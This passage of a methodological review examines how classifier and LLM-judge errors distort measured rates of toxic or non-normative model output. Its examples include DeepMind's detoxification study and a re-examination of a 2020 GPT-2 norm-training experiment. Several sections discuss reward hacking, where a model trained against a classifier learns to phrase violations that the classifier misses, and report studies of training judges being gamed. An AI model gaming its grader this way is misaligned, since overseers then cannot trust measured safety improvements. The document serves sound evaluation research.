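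The restrictions come from the human labels. In the example with 1,000 labels, the judge caught 9 of 10 violations and wrongly flagged 30 of 990 acceptable outputs. The method's default would restrict sensitivity to between about 0.71 and 0.94, and the share of acceptable outputs flagged to between about 2.5 and 3.8 percent. These restrictions change the result only if the large set of flags would otherwise move the estimated error rates outside those ranges.

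The method reduced the mean squared error by up to about 9 percent, compared with tuned prediction-powered inference, when estimating how often a small language model misclassified Jigsaw's toxic comments. A 9 percent reduction has about the same effect as collecting 10 percent more human labels. The method did about as well at estimating how often the chatbot Alpaca gave unsafe answers. A version that groups outputs by the judge's confidence and estimates error rates separately for each group reduced the error by up to about 23 percent on the first task and more than 30 percent on the second. The gains were largest when there were few labels.

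The restrictions can also bias the estimate. Shen and colleagues show that if they fix the judge's error rates at slightly wrong values, the estimate stays wrong however many outputs the judge scores. At a violation rate of 1 percent, an error in the assumed false positive rate shifts the estimate 99 times as much as an equal error in the assumed sensitivity. Their theory covers only fixed values, but in practice they calculate the limits from the same labels as the estimate.

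A researcher may also want to keep labelling until the interval is narrow enough, but an ordinary interval becomes unreliable if the researcher checks it repeatedly and chooses when to stop. *Anytime-Valid Empirical Likelihood Inference from LLM Annotations with Adaptive Human Auditing* (2026) presents a method whose intervals remain valid under repeated checking. To estimate the share of headlines in a dataset that were misinformation, the method needed 616 human labels for an interval 0.10 wide, while the best competing method needed 742.

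The flexibility requires many extra labels. More than half of those headlines were misinformation, and at that rate, a researcher who fixed the sample size in advance could get an interval of the same width from a random sample of about 380 headlines, without using an LLM.

### Error rates from different text

Collecting thousands of labels for each model is expensive, so it is tempting to reuse error rates from an earlier study or from the classifier's documentation. The potential gain is large. By Shen and colleagues' formula, knowing the exact error rates in the running example would halve the best interval in the table, from ± 0.25 to ± 0.12 points. But each correction makes a different assumption about how the labelled text relates to the outputs being measured:

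| Correction | What must be the same in both sets of text |
|---|---|
| Rogan-Gladen | Sensitivity and specificity |
| Prediction-powered inference | The average difference between human and classifier labels |
| Multiplying by precision | Precision (and the classifier must miss nothing) |
| Constrained likelihood | Sensitivity, specificity and the violation rate |

Lee and colleagues prefer Rogan-Gladen for this reason, despite its wide intervals. Suppose that a team checks the running example's classifier on 500 violations and 500 acceptable outputs. The classifier flags 450 of the violations and 15 of the acceptable outputs, for a total of 465, which is 35 fewer than the 500 violations the raters identified. Prediction-powered inference would therefore add 3.5 points to the flagged rate and report 7.4 percent. Rogan-Gladen would still give the correct 1 percent, because the sensitivity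 and specificity are the same as before.

Rogan-Gladen was also the only method that stayed accurate in Lee and colleagues' simulation of this situation, but the simulation kept the judge's sensitivity and specificity constant. Real test sets may contain more blatant violations than a chatbot produces, or acceptable texts that are easier to recognise, and the judge's sensitivity and specificity then change between the test set and the chatbot's output.

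*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows how much a judge's error rates can vary between models. When Mistral Large judged answers to the same set of biology questions, its Youden's J was 0.38 for one model's answers and 0.09 for another's, a difference that can reverse a comparison between models. The Rogan-Gladen correction divides any mismatch in the error rates by J. When J is 0.87, as in the running example, this makes little difference, but when J is 0.09, it magnifies the mismatch about elevenfold.

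More labels from the wrong text make the problem harder to notice. Suppose a chatbot's true rate is 1 percent, and a classifier has a specificity of 0.97 on its answers but 0.98 on news comments. A researcher who corrected the chatbot's rate using 55,000 labelled comments would get 2.1 percent, with an interval from about 1.9 to 2.3 percent. The true rate is far outside that interval, but the researcher could not tell this from the calculation.

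A quick check on the chatbot's own answers might not reveal the mismatch either. Among 500 acceptable answers, the researcher would expect 10 wrong flags at a specificity of 0.98 and 15 at 0.97, a difference that chance could easily produce.

Even labels from the same source can mislead if the researcher picks them for convenience. Dobi and colleagues point out that an LLM may make more mistakes on content that many people see or that looks risky. They therefore draw their validation labels with the same sampling probabilities as the content they measure.

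*Partial Identification from LLM Prompts* (2026) explains that without human labels, a researcher can only put bounds on the rate. Asking several models or rewording the question does not remove this limit, because the answers may share the same errors. If a researcher assumes only that sensitivity is at least 0.80 and specificity at least 0.95, a flagged rate of 3.87 percent is compatible with any human-judged rate from 0 to 4.8 percent.

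## Comparing models and detoxification methods

Researchers often care less about a model's exact rate than about which of two models produces non-normative output less often. They can safely skip the corrections for classifier error only if the classifier makes the same mistakes, equally often, on both models.

### Errors that differ between models

When a classifier has the same sensitivity (Se) and specificity (Sp) on two models, Fiedler shows that:

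difference in flagged rates = (Se + Sp − 1) × difference in human-judged rates

If a classifier has a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.97, a true gap of 2 percentage points between two models' violation rates becomes a gap of 1.74 points between their flagged rates. The model with more violations still has the higher flagged rate.

Now suppose that raters would judge 4 percent of the outputs of both models to be violations. The classifier's sensitivity is 0.90 on both, but its specificity is 0.99 on model A and 0.97 on model B, perhaps because model B swears harmlessly more often. Among 10,000 outputs from each model:

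| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| **Violations caught** | 360 | 360 |
| **Acceptable outputs wrongly flagged** | 96 | 288 |
| **Flagged rate** | 4.6% | 6.5% |

Model B looks about 40 percent worse, although the two models are equally good. Even if only 3 percent of its outputs were violations, its measured rate would be 5.6 percent, and it would still look worse.

A classifier can score well overall and still make errors at different rates in the conditions being compared. Crayton (2026), in *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer*, asked six models about cities, films and scientists that do not exist, then compared six follow-up prompts that put different kinds of pressure on the model. An automatic scorer labelled whether each response made an unsupported claim. Its F1 was 0.916 on a balanced sample of 288 responses, but it wrongly flagged between 2.6 and 33.3 percent of acceptable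 responses, depending on the prompt. The 33.3 percent figure is based on only 21 acceptable responses, and a statistical test could not rule out equal error rates across the prompts.

Crayton's matched comparison is stronger evidence. Across 300 model-question pairs, the scorer's rate of unsupported claims was 9.3 points higher when the model was told to trust its own knowledge than under a neutral prompt. When a separate LLM rated the same responses, the rise was only 2.3 points, which could easily be chance. Two other comparisons had the same direction under both graders. Because the reference labels also came from a language model, the study cannot show which grader was right, but it does show that graders can disagree on the size of an effect despite a high F1.

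Fiedler found a case in which raw judge scores reversed the order of two models. Gemma 3 12B's accuracy on biology questions was 4.8 points higher than Qwen 2.5 7B's, but the judge Mistral Large scored it 12.7 points lower. A second judge, Gemma 4 31B, also reversed the order. Correcting both models' scores with the same error rates widened the reversed gap to 33 points. Tuned prediction-powered inference with separate labels for each model restored the correct order but overestimated the gap at about 15 points. The study measured correct answers, but the same arithmetic applies to harmful ones.

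### The 2021 detoxification experiment

Welbl and colleagues, at DeepMind, tested whether methods that lower a model's Perspective scores also make its text less toxic to people. They started with a standard model of 1.4 billion parameters, trained on a large collection of web pages called C4, and tried three ways of making it less toxic:

- They removed training documents that Perspective scored above a threshold and trained a new model on the rest. The strictest threshold, 0.05, left 22 percent of the documents.
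- They filtered the outputs with a separate BERT classifier. The model wrote up to four continuations of each prompt, stopping at the first with a BERT score below 0.01. If none qualified, they kept the one with the lowest score.
- They used PPLM to steer the model as it wrote.

The toxicity probabilities over 25 outputs of up to 20 tokens were:

| | Toxic prompts | Non-toxic prompts |
|---|---|---|
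| **Standard model** | 0.87 | 0.44 |
| **PPLM** | 0.76 | 0.25 |
| **Strictest training filter** | 0.41 | 0.17 |
| **Output filter** | 0.31 | 0.05 |
| **Strictest training filter and output filter** | 0.08 | 0.01 |
| **All three** | 0.08 | 0.01 |

They then prepared 300 longer continuations for each setting and gave each one to at least three raters from a pool of 49. The raters saw the prompt but judged only whether the continuation added to its toxicity. The researchers discarded answers of "not sure", counted "toxic" and "very toxic" as 1, and averaged the scores. They had oversampled texts with high Perspective scores, so they weighted the results to compensate. Krippendorff's alpha was 0.49 for the standard model's outputs, so the raters agreed well beyond chance but still disagreed often.

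The average human score fell along with the average Perspective score, and the two scores ranked the methods similarly. This is good evidence that the methods worked and that Perspective could distinguish a strongly detoxified model from an untreated one.

Perspective was much less reliable at picking out the toxic outputs that remained. When models had been strongly detoxified, raters judged most of the continuations scoring above 0.75 to be harmless. These included a description of a beer, which scored 0.90, and an advertisement for double bass and bassoon lessons, which scored 0.95. Five of the seven examples printed from one such model contain a word like "spiciness" or "spiccato", whose first four letters spell an ethnic slur. This may have raised their scores, although Welbl and colleagues do not discuss it.

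Some of this was to be expected, since violations had become rarer. The output filter probably made it worse. BERT had already rejected most texts that it classified as toxic, so many of the remaining high scores came from texts that BERT and Perspective rated differently. Some samples in this part of the study are very small. For example, the model with all three treatments had only three samples in the top quarter of the score range.

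The result matters most for comparisons between methods that already have low toxicity scores. If one method has a toxicity probability of 0.02 and another 0.01, text wrongly flagged as toxic could account for the whole difference. Welbl and colleagues concluded that lowering the score further might not make the text any less toxic in people's judgment.

### Identity terms and dialect

Classifiers can also make more mistakes on text about some groups than others. Hartmann and colleagues note that in Jigsaw's own early tests, Perspective scored harmless sentences such as "I am a gay man" as toxic. Researchers have linked such errors to training data in which identity words appear disproportionately often in toxic comments.

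Welbl and colleagues found signs of the same problem in their flagged outputs. The word "gay" appeared in 0.7 percent of all outputs from the standard model and in 4.1 percent of those that scored above 0.5. For the model with the strictest training filter, it appeared in 30.2 percent of the outputs above 0.5. Between the same two models, the share of outputs above 0.5 that contained "muslim" rose from 3.9 to 11.7 percent.

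Part of the increase may simply reflect the disappearance of other kinds of toxic text. One of the researchers read 50 of the flagged continuations and judged 32 percent to be false positives, 34 percent toxic and 34 percent unclear. Still, the classifier will tend to wrongly flag more text from a model that often writes about gay people, even respectfully, than from one that avoids the subject.

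The researchers also used tweets as prompts, some in African-American English and some in White-aligned English, the dataset's term for the language of tweets associated with white Americans:

| | African-American English prompts | White-aligned English prompts |
|---|---|---|
| **Standard model, toxicity probability** | 0.72 | 0.59 |
| **Standard model, average human score** | 0.11 | 0.10 |
| **Filtered model, toxicity probability** | 0.22 | 0.14 |
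| **Filtered model, average human score** | 0.02 | 0.04 |

Perspective scores differed clearly between the dialects, while human ratings showed almost no difference. Welbl and colleagues therefore caution against relying on automatic scores alone.

The human result is imprecise because it comes from only 100 outputs per model and dialect. For the standard model, a 95 percent interval for the difference in human scores between dialects runs from about −8 to +10 points. The automatic figures, 0.72 and 0.59, cover 25 outputs per prompt. If every prompt carried the same risk, they would correspond to about 5.0 and 3.5 percent of individual outputs, a gap too small for 100 ratings per dialect to detect. The experiment is therefore consistent with a biased classifier but does not prove bias by itself. Hartmann and colleagues cite several other studies in which classifiers over-flagged African-American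 English.

The flagged rate also does not measure the side effects of detoxification. The strictest training filter made the model about as poor at predicting web text as an unfiltered model with a third as many parameters. The training filters hurt prediction more for tweets in African-American English than for tweets in White-aligned English, and more for text about female actors than about male ones. A ranking based only on toxicity would place the model higher if this loss led it to write less of the text that Perspective wrongly flags.

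### Filtering and grading with one classifier

Researchers sometimes use the same classifier to reduce violations and to measure the reduction. In the first example, the classifier flagged 40 of 1,000 outputs and missed 20 of the 50 violations. If a developer blocks every flagged output and measures the rest with the same classifier, the flagged rate is zero. Raters would still find 20 violations among the remaining 960 outputs, so by their judgments the rate would have fallen from 5 percent to 2.1 percent.

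A model trained to lower a classifier's score may learn to phrase violations in ways the classifier misses, instead of learning to avoid violations.

Researchers often used Perspective for several of these roles at once. Hartmann and colleagues describe its use in filtering training data, labeling examples for detoxification methods such as DExperts, and grading the resulting models. If Perspective wrongly removes harmless African-American English from the training data, the new model may write less of it. Perspective then flags fewer of the model's outputs, which makes the original mistake look like an improvement.

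Welbl and colleagues chose BERT for their output filter so that Perspective would not grade its own selections. They did use Perspective for both the training filter and the grading, but they also compared both classifiers with the human raters. The table gives the Spearman correlations:

| | Perspective and raters | BERT and raters |
|---|---|---|
| **Standard model** | 0.49 | 0.59 |
| **Strictest training filter (uses Perspective)** | 0.30 | 0.54 |
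| **Output filter (uses BERT)** | 0.35 | 0.62 |
| **Both filters** | 0.17 | 0.43 |

The results for the training filter are consistent with the circularity argument. Perspective agreed less with the raters after it had filtered the data, while BERT's agreement changed little. But with the output filter, BERT still agreed with the raters on texts it had selected itself, and Perspective did worse. This shows that a separate grader is not automatically better, but it does not show that Perspective deteriorated under the output filter, because with about 300 texts per setting, differences smaller than about 0.15 could be chance.

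A separate grader helps to the extent that its mistakes differ from the filter's. If a second classifier caught 60 percent of violations independently of the filter, it would find about 12 of the 20 the filter missed. If both were trained on the same labels, it might find only two or three. BERT was separate from Perspective, but it was trained on comments released by Jigsaw, which develops Perspective, so it probably shared some of Perspective's criteria for toxicity.

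A language model used as a judge can also share mistakes with the models it grades. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that judges overestimated the accuracy of models weaker than themselves, especially models from the same provider. A judge marks a wrong answer as right when it would have given the same answer itself. The test used questions with correct answers, so the finding may not fully apply to judgments of harm. It still suggests that a company should be careful about using its own model to compare its products with a competitor's.

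*Dual-Adversarial Safety Alignment* (2026) tests a method for making reasoning models safer, using Llama Guard as the main judge and a DeepSeek-based model as a second. On 252 prompts, Llama Guard rated the original model's response unsafe and the new model's response safe. The second judge agreed that 246 of the new responses were safe, but it also rated 100 of the original responses to those 246 prompts safe. It therefore confirmed the change from unsafe to safe in only 146 of the 252 cases, or 58 percent.

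The researchers attribute this mainly to the DeepSeek judge's stricter standard for calling a response unsafe. That is plausible, but the check covers only cases that Llama Guard had already counted as improvements, so it omits any improvements that only the DeepSeek judge would have found. The check is better evidence that the new model's responses are mostly safe than that the improvement is as large as claimed.

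### Style, apologies and refusals

Models differ in tone and layout, and judges react to both. Eiras, Zemour and colleagues (2025), in *Know Thy Judge*, took 100 model responses, half of them harmful, and had a language model rewrite them in other styles. Human annotators gave the rewritten versions almost exactly the same labels as the originals. The judges often did not. When the responses read like stories, the share of harmful ones that each judge missed changed as follows:

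| Judge | Original style | Story style |
|---|---|---|
| **HarmBench classifier** | 12% | 36% |
| **ShieldGemma** | 50% | 70% |
| **WildGuard** | 2% | 12% |
| **Llama Guard 3** | 4% | 2% |

The HarmBench classifier also wrongly flagged fewer responses when they were written as stories, so its overall flagged rate fell from 55 to 39 percent. A comparison between a model that writes plainly and one that tells stories could therefore show a gap of 16 percentage points even if their responses were equally harmful. The exact figures are uncertain because there were only 50 harmful responses. Bullet points had little effect on any of the judges' ratings.

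Apologies can mislead an LLM judge too, because models often apologise when they refuse a harmful request. In *Safer or Luckier?*, Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant (2025) asked 11 LLM judges which of two responses was safer. In one test, the responses were identical except that one began with an apology. GPT-4 Turbo chose the apologetic version almost every time, although the right answer was a tie.

The effect was smaller in a more realistic test that compared responses from different models. Adding an apology to one model's responses raised its win rate by up to 15 points with some judges, but lowered it by 8 points with Command R. Longer wording made almost no difference. The order of the responses had a larger effect, moving win rates by up to 29 points, so researchers should run such comparisons in both orders. A judge that labels one response at a time avoids this order bias, though an apology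 may still affect its labels.

Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant also found that judges that agreed more with people were not necessarily less affected by apologies and other surface features. If most safe responses in a validation sample contain an apology, a judge can score well just by detecting apologies. Combining several judges reduced the problem but did not remove it.

A disclaimer at the end of a response can have a similar effect. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2026) describes a model that gave step-by-step instructions for an advertising campaign using a deepfake of a person without their permission. The judge accepted the answer because it ended with a short discussion of ethics. This is a single example, but a model that regularly adds such endings could score better than it should.

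Telling the judge to ignore tone may not keep style from affecting its verdicts. *Style Over Substance* (2026) reports that verdicts flipped when researchers changed the style of responses but not their content, even though the prompts explicitly told the judge to grade the content and disregard the tone.

Refusals can instead raise the rate. Llama Guard 3 has flagged refusals that describe the refused request, so a model that explains its refusals at length may appear more harmful than one that declines in a sentence.

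### Pairing and resampling by prompt

A fair comparison requires giving both models the same prompts, system prompt, sampling settings, length limit and number of outputs per prompt, k. One version of the classifier, with one threshold, should score all the outputs. A difference in any of these can by itself change a rate or a ranking.

The researcher also has to allow for the fact that outputs to the same prompt resemble each other. If a prompt has already produced one violation, it is more likely than average to produce another. With N prompts, k outputs for each and a correlation of ρ between outputs to the same prompt, the outputs carry about as much information as this many independent ones:

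effective number = N × k / (1 + (k − 1) × ρ)

For 1,000 prompts with 25 outputs each and a correlation of 0.3 between outputs from the same prompt, the effective sample size is 25,000 / 8.2, or about 3,000. At a flagged rate of 4 percent, the correct 95 percent interval is about ± 0.70 percentage points. Treating all 25,000 outputs as independent gives ± 0.24 points, an interval only about a third as wide.

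Adding prompts helps far more than taking more outputs from each prompt. With the 1,000 prompts, the effective number of outputs cannot exceed 1,000 / 0.3, or about 3,300, however many the researcher takes from each. Taking 5 outputs from each of 5,000 prompts also gives 25,000 outputs, but these are equivalent to about 11,400 independent ones.

When both models are given the same prompts, the researcher can subtract model B's flagged rate from model A's for each prompt, then average the differences. This pairing removes much of the variation caused by some prompts being riskier than others. Suppose that both models' rates have an interval of ± 0.70 points and correlate at 0.6 across prompts. The interval for their difference is then about ± 0.6 points with pairing and ± 1.0 without it, so the researcher could detect a difference of 0.8 points only with pairing.

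The bootstrap, a method that estimates uncertainty by resampling the data, can handle both problems. The researcher:

1. Draws 1,000 prompts at random from the original 1,000, allowing repeats.
2. Keeps all the outputs of both models for every prompt drawn.
3. Calculates the difference between the models' flagged rates.
4. Repeats this several thousand times and takes the range that contains the middle 95 percent of the differences.

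Resampling individual outputs instead of prompts would make the interval too narrow. Related prompts, such as translations or rewordings of one another, also need to be resampled together. Crayton's 300 matched pairs contained only 112 different questions because several models had answered the same ones, so the study resampled questions rather than pairs.

Sampling more outputs does not correct for a classifier whose error rates differ between the models. Katoch, Selby and colleagues (2026), in *Accounting for Bias Enables Sustainable LLM Evaluation*, criticise leaderboards for responding to biased judges by running ever more comparisons. In the example of two equally good models with flagged rates of 4.6 and 6.5 percent, a larger sample would only make the false difference look more certain.

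The researcher therefore needs human labels for outputs from both models, preferably in response to the same prompts. Crayton recommends calculating the difference between the models on those outputs twice, once with the classifier's labels and once with the human labels, and reporting how much the two results differ, with an interval.

### Rankings that survive classifier errors

A ranking of models can be trustworthy even if the rates it is based on are inaccurate. One way to check is to calculate how much the classifier's error rates would have to differ between the models to produce the observed gap. A two-point difference in specificity could explain flagged rates of 4.6 and 6.5 percent. Explaining rates of 5 and 25 percent would require a difference of about 20 points, which a fairly small set of human labels would reveal.

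Crayton ran a similar check on the reference labels. Changing 7 of 600 labels was enough to erase the 2.3-point effect. The largest effect, 16.7 points, took 50 changes to erase.

Agreement among different judges is also useful, though judges can share mistakes, as *A Coin Flip for Safety* found. *0%, 45%, or 99%* (2026) used four judges from several companies to score the same stored responses from 40 test conditions. Their attack success rates differed by a factor of two to four, mostly because some judges were stricter about partly finished code. All four still agreed on which condition was worse, so the direction of that result is more trustworthy than any of the rates.

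Models with similar rates are harder to rank. *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?* (2026) ranked six models under 12 versions of a judge's prompt and found an average Kendall's tau of 0.89. Kendall's tau is the share of model pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders, so on average two prompts disagreed about fewer than one of the 15 pairs. The safest and least safe models almost never changed places, but some in the middle did. Rewording the prompt tests only sensitivity to wording, so it would not reveal a bias that appears under all 12 versions.

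Some developers now claim that their benchmarks support only relative results. The evaluator in *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026) missed 16.4 percent of violations and wrongly flagged 37.9 percent of safe responses, so it could flag about 38 percent of a perfectly safe system's responses. The paper warns against treating the benchmark's rates as precise, and the benchmark instead grades each system against a fixed reference.

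This deals with errors that all the systems share, but not with errors that differ between them. At those error rates, a true gap of 10 points would appear as about 4.6 points. If the evaluator wrongly flagged one safe system's responses five points more often than another's, the difference would look like a true gap of about 11 points in violations. A small gap on such a benchmark is therefore weak evidence of a real difference, though a gap of 30 points would be hard to attribute to these errors alone.

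Publishing the classifier's error rates for each model would let readers judge this. *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) does so, using 600 human-labelled responses, and calls the breakdown preliminary. Divided among the models, 600 labels are enough to detect large differences in error rates but not small ones. A researcher would need about 760 human-labelled acceptable outputs from each model to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference between specificities of 0.99 and 0.97.

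## A published reduction in non-normative text, re-examined

In 2020, Peng and colleagues trained GPT-2 against a classifier and reported a 27 to 61 percent reduction in its non-normative text. They also published human-judged rates for the model before and after training, which not all such studies do, so readers can check how much of the reduction the human raters also found.

### How the experiment worked

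Peng and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2 on collections of stories and used a norm classifier with a policy gradient method, a form of reinforcement learning, to discourage non-normative sentences. The model writes a continuation and the classifier labels it. The training update makes that continuation less probable if the label is "non-normative" and more probable if it is "normative".

The update depends only on the classifier's label. If the classifier wrongly flags a harmless sentence, the model learns to avoid similar sentences, and if the classifier misses a violation, the model learns to write more sentences like that one.

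Three of the five datasets were story collections: science fiction plot summaries, the plot handbook *Plotto*, and ROCstories, a set of short stories about everyday life. The other two contained toxicity and sentiment data. The researchers then counted non-normative outputs with the same classifier that had supplied the penalty. As a second measure, at least three crowd workers judged each sentence in a sample, and the majority decided its label. The paper does not report how often the workers agreed, so we can't tell how many labels had only a narrow majority.

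Frazier and colleagues had trained the science fiction classifier in earlier work, first on the *Goofus & Gallant* comic and then on labelled plot summaries. They asked the labellers to consider whether the behaviour would be surprising in context, and to judge it by the standards of the fictional universe. This differs slightly from asking whether the behaviour breaks a norm, since a villain's betrayal of an ally can break a norm without being surprising.

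### The classifier's figures and the raters' figures

For the science fiction model, the two measures gave these rates of non-normative text:

| | Before | After | Relative fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Classifier** | 35.11% | 15.79% | 55% |
| **Raters** | 26.58% | 18.27% | 31% |

Both measures show an improvement, but the classifier's is much larger. The raters' percentages correspond to 80 violations in 301 outputs before training and 55 in 301 after.

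The classifier and the raters agreed closely on *Plotto* and ROCstories. In relative terms, they disagreed most on toxicity. For a model trained on a balanced toxicity dataset, the rate fell by 35 percent according to the classifier and by 13 percent according to the raters. The raters' figure is well below the bottom of the headline range.

The human samples were small, about 50 outputs per model for *Plotto* and ROCstories, so the raters' figures need intervals. For two independent samples, a 95 percent interval for the fall is:

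(p₁ − p₂) ± 1.96 × √[p₁(1 − p₁)/n₁ + p₂(1 − p₂)/n₂]

Here p₁ and p₂ are the human-judged rates before and after training, and n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of outputs judged. The intervals below are new calculations from the published percentages and treat every output as independent.

| | Fall in the human-judged rate | Approximate 95 percent interval |
|---|---|---|
| **ROCstories** | 36 points | 18 to 53 points |
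| ***Plotto*** | 20 points | 1 to 38 points |
| **Science fiction** | 8 points | 2 to 15 points |
| **Balanced toxicity** | 4 points | −5 to 13 points |

The ROCstories result is solid evidence that the method reduced violations, although the size of the reduction is very uncertain. The science fiction result probably reflects a real improvement too. The toxicity result is compatible with no improvement or a slight worsening.

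The *Plotto* result is borderline, because its interval would include zero if it were a tenth wider. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) shows that intervals of this kind are too narrow when samples are small. In its simulations of a single model with 100 test items, 95 percent intervals contained the true value only 92.5 percent of the time. The close agreement between classifier and raters on *Plotto* offers limited reassurance, because with about 50 outputs per model the raters' figure could easily have been 15 points higher or lower.

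The science fiction sample is large enough to show a discrepancy between the classifier and the raters. The classifier's rate fell by 19.3 points, which is outside the raters' interval of 2 to 15 points. In relative terms, the classifier's rate fell by 55 percent, also outside the raters' interval of about 7 to 49 percent.

### A fall too large for a classifier with constant errors

If a classifier's error rates are the same for two models, the difference it measures between them cannot be larger than the true difference. A fall of 8.3 points in violations should therefore have lowered the rate of flags by at most 8.3 points. That rate fell by 19.3 points, so unless the excess is due to chance, the classifier's error rates changed.

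Frazier and colleagues published enough about their science fiction classifier to make the test more specific. Its accuracy on human-written summaries was 87.4 percent. With "normative" as the positive class, its precision was 0.94 and its recall 0.85. These figures imply that it correctly flagged about 91 percent of non-normative sentences and wrongly flagged 15 percent of normative ones.

If the classifier had made errors at the same rates on GPT-2's text, it would have flagged about 35 percent of the text before training, when raters judged 26.58 percent non-normative. That is almost exactly the rate Peng and colleagues reported. After training, when raters judged 18.27 percent non-normative, it would have flagged about 29 percent, but the reported figure was 15.79 percent. Sampling error in the human-judged rate could move the 29 percent prediction by only about three points either way,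 which is too little to explain the gap.

The old error rates also cannot be used to correct the result. With them, the Rogan-Gladen formula converts the two flagged rates to 26 percent before training and 1 percent after, but raters found 18 percent after training.

The classifier's errors changed direction after training in four of the paper's seven before-and-after pairs, counting the toxicity and sentiment runs. In three of those four, including science fiction, the classifier flagged more text than the raters did before training and less after it. In the fourth, it flagged less than the raters before training and more after it. In the remaining three pairs, it flagged more than the raters both times.

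A move from overcounting to undercounting would be expected if the model had learned to satisfy the classifier. A classifier with constant error rates can only move from undercounting to overcounting, because as violations become rarer, there are fewer of them to miss and more acceptable sentences to flag wrongly. Constant error rates could explain the one pair that moved in that direction and the three that overcounted throughout.

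But three pairs out of seven is weak evidence. The direction changed in four pairs, and three of those changed in the suspicious direction. If both directions were equally likely, at least three of the four would do so 31 percent of the time. Some of the changes may also be noise. In the science fiction run, the final undercount was only 2.5 points, while the human-judged rate after training has a margin of error of about 4.4 points. The difference between the two falls is much better evidence than the final undercount.

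Even a real change in the error rates does not show that the model was hiding violations. Two very different outcomes fit the science fiction results, assuming that the classifier and the raters judged comparable outputs. The "before" column uses the error rates from Frazier and colleagues:

| Per 1,000 outputs | Before | After, if wrong flags disappeared | After, if wrong flags stayed as common |
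|---|---|---|---|
| **Violations caught** | 243 | 158 | 35 |
| **Violations missed** | 23 | 25 | 148 |
| **Acceptable outputs wrongly flagged** | 110 | 0 | 123 |
| **Total flagged** | 353 | 158 | 158 |

In the first outcome, the model stopped writing the harmless sentences that the classifier used to flag by mistake, perhaps because it wrote fewer battle scenes in which nobody did anything wrong. The classifier missed about as many violations as before, and the measured improvement was inflated only because the mistaken flags had disappeared. In the second outcome, most of the remaining violations took forms that the classifier did not recognise. A developer who planned to use the same classifier as a safety filter could accept the first outcome but not the second.

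### What 81 to 90 percent accuracy leaves open

Peng and colleagues knew that their classifier had been trained on sentences written by people and was judging sentences written by GPT-2. They compared its labels with human judgements of generated text, found it 81 to 90 percent accurate depending on the dataset, and inferred that the shift from human to generated text did not matter.

The check shows that the classifier still worked on machine-written sentences, but accuracy in this range is not enough to validate a before-and-after comparison. Suppose a classifier is 90 percent accurate on both models, but all its errors are false positives before training and false negatives after it. The flagged rate would then fall by 20 points even if the number of violations stayed the same. That is more than the unexplained part of the fall in the science fiction run, which is 11 points.

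A program that never flagged anything would have agreed with the raters on 82 percent of the trained science fiction model's outputs, which is inside the reported accuracy range. A classifier can also have high overall accuracy while missing much of the rarer class. On sentences from *Plotto*, Frazier and colleagues' best BERT classifier was 83.8 percent accurate but recognised only 54.9 percent of the sentences in the rarer of the two classes.

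The accuracy range can even be used as evidence against the inference. If it also applied to the trained science fiction model, the classifier would have made between 100 and 190 mistakes per 1,000 outputs. It flagged 158 outputs per 1,000, and the raters' rate implies 183 violations, so misses must have outnumbered wrong flags by 25. The classifier would therefore have missed roughly 63 to 108 violations, or between a third and three fifths of the total, compared with probably about a tenth before training. The true figures would be somewhere between the two outcomes in the table.

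This result is conditional because the accuracy on that one model's outputs might have been above 90 percent. A reader would need the counts of right flags, wrong flags and misses for each model to settle the question.

These problems are visible only because Peng and colleagues paid for human ratings and published them beside the classifier's rates, including the less flattering ones. With the classifier's rates alone, the paper would have reported a 55 percent reduction for science fiction, and readers could not have known whether people would notice it.

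### Running the study now

Researchers still train language models against automatic judges, and some now include the check for this problem in the experiment. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei et al., 2026) trained models to answer medical and science questions, with one LLM judge marking each answer against a list of criteria. A separate panel of three stronger judges from different companies marked the same answers but had no influence on training. The panel's members agreed with human graders about as well as human graders agree with one another.

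At regular checkpoints, they took the criteria that the training judge had newly marked as satisfied and calculated the share that all three panel members rejected. With GPT-4o mini as the training judge, this share rose from 39 to 65 percent on medical questions and from 63 to 75 percent on science questions. With a stronger training judge, it stayed between 15 and 28 percent and did not rise. A better classifier would therefore probably have narrowed but not closed the gap that Peng and colleagues' raters revealed.

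In the science fiction run, the non-normative rate fell by 19.3 points in the classifier's labels and by 8.3 points in the human ratings. By a crude version of this calculation, about 57 percent of the apparent improvement had no counterpart in the human ratings.

Measuring only at the start and end of training can also miss a reversal. Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Dropout*, scored a model every 20 steps with both its training judge and a stronger one. In one medical run, the stronger judge's score rose until around step 240 and then declined, while the training judge's score kept rising until the run ended at step 600. If a similar reversal happened while GPT-2 was being trained, an earlier version of the science fiction model may have written fewer violations than the final one.

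Yang and colleagues treat this divergence as the warning sign, not the size of the gap between the judges, because a fixed bias in either judge could not make one curve fall while the other rises. They acknowledge that the test can't rule out a reference judge whose errors change as the model changes. A rerun of the 2020 study would therefore need people to label outputs from several stages of training, even if a second judge scored every checkpoint.

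It would need a lot more of those labels. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a real fall of 4 points from a starting rate of about 30 percent, raters would have to judge roughly 2,000 outputs from each model. Giving both models the same prompts would make the labels go further. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, shows that the standard error (SE) of the difference is then:

SE = √(SE₁² + SE₂² − 2 × SE₁ × SE₂ × correlation)

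SE₁ and SE₂ are the standard errors of the two rates, and the correlation is between the two models' results on the same prompts. With a correlation of 0.3, the science fiction interval would narrow from 2–15 points to about 3–14 points.

Researchers would probably replace the comic-strip classifier with a general language model. *AI Models Exceed Individual Human Accuracy in Predicting Everyday Social Norms* (Strimling, Karlsson and colleagues, 2025) asked models to predict how appropriate Americans would find 555 everyday scenarios, such as laughing at a job interview. GPT-4.5's predictions were closer to the average rating than any of the 555 participants' ratings were, and GPT-5's were closer than those of 97.8 percent of participants.

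The comparison favours the models, because their task was to predict the average rating, while the participants gave their own opinions. It still suggests that a current model would predict American norms much more accurately than a network trained on a few hundred comic panels. But GPT-4.5 made some large mistakes, such as predicting 2.7 out of 9 for reading in church, which people rated 6.4. The models' errors were also correlated, so a second model might miss many of the same violations as the one used in training.

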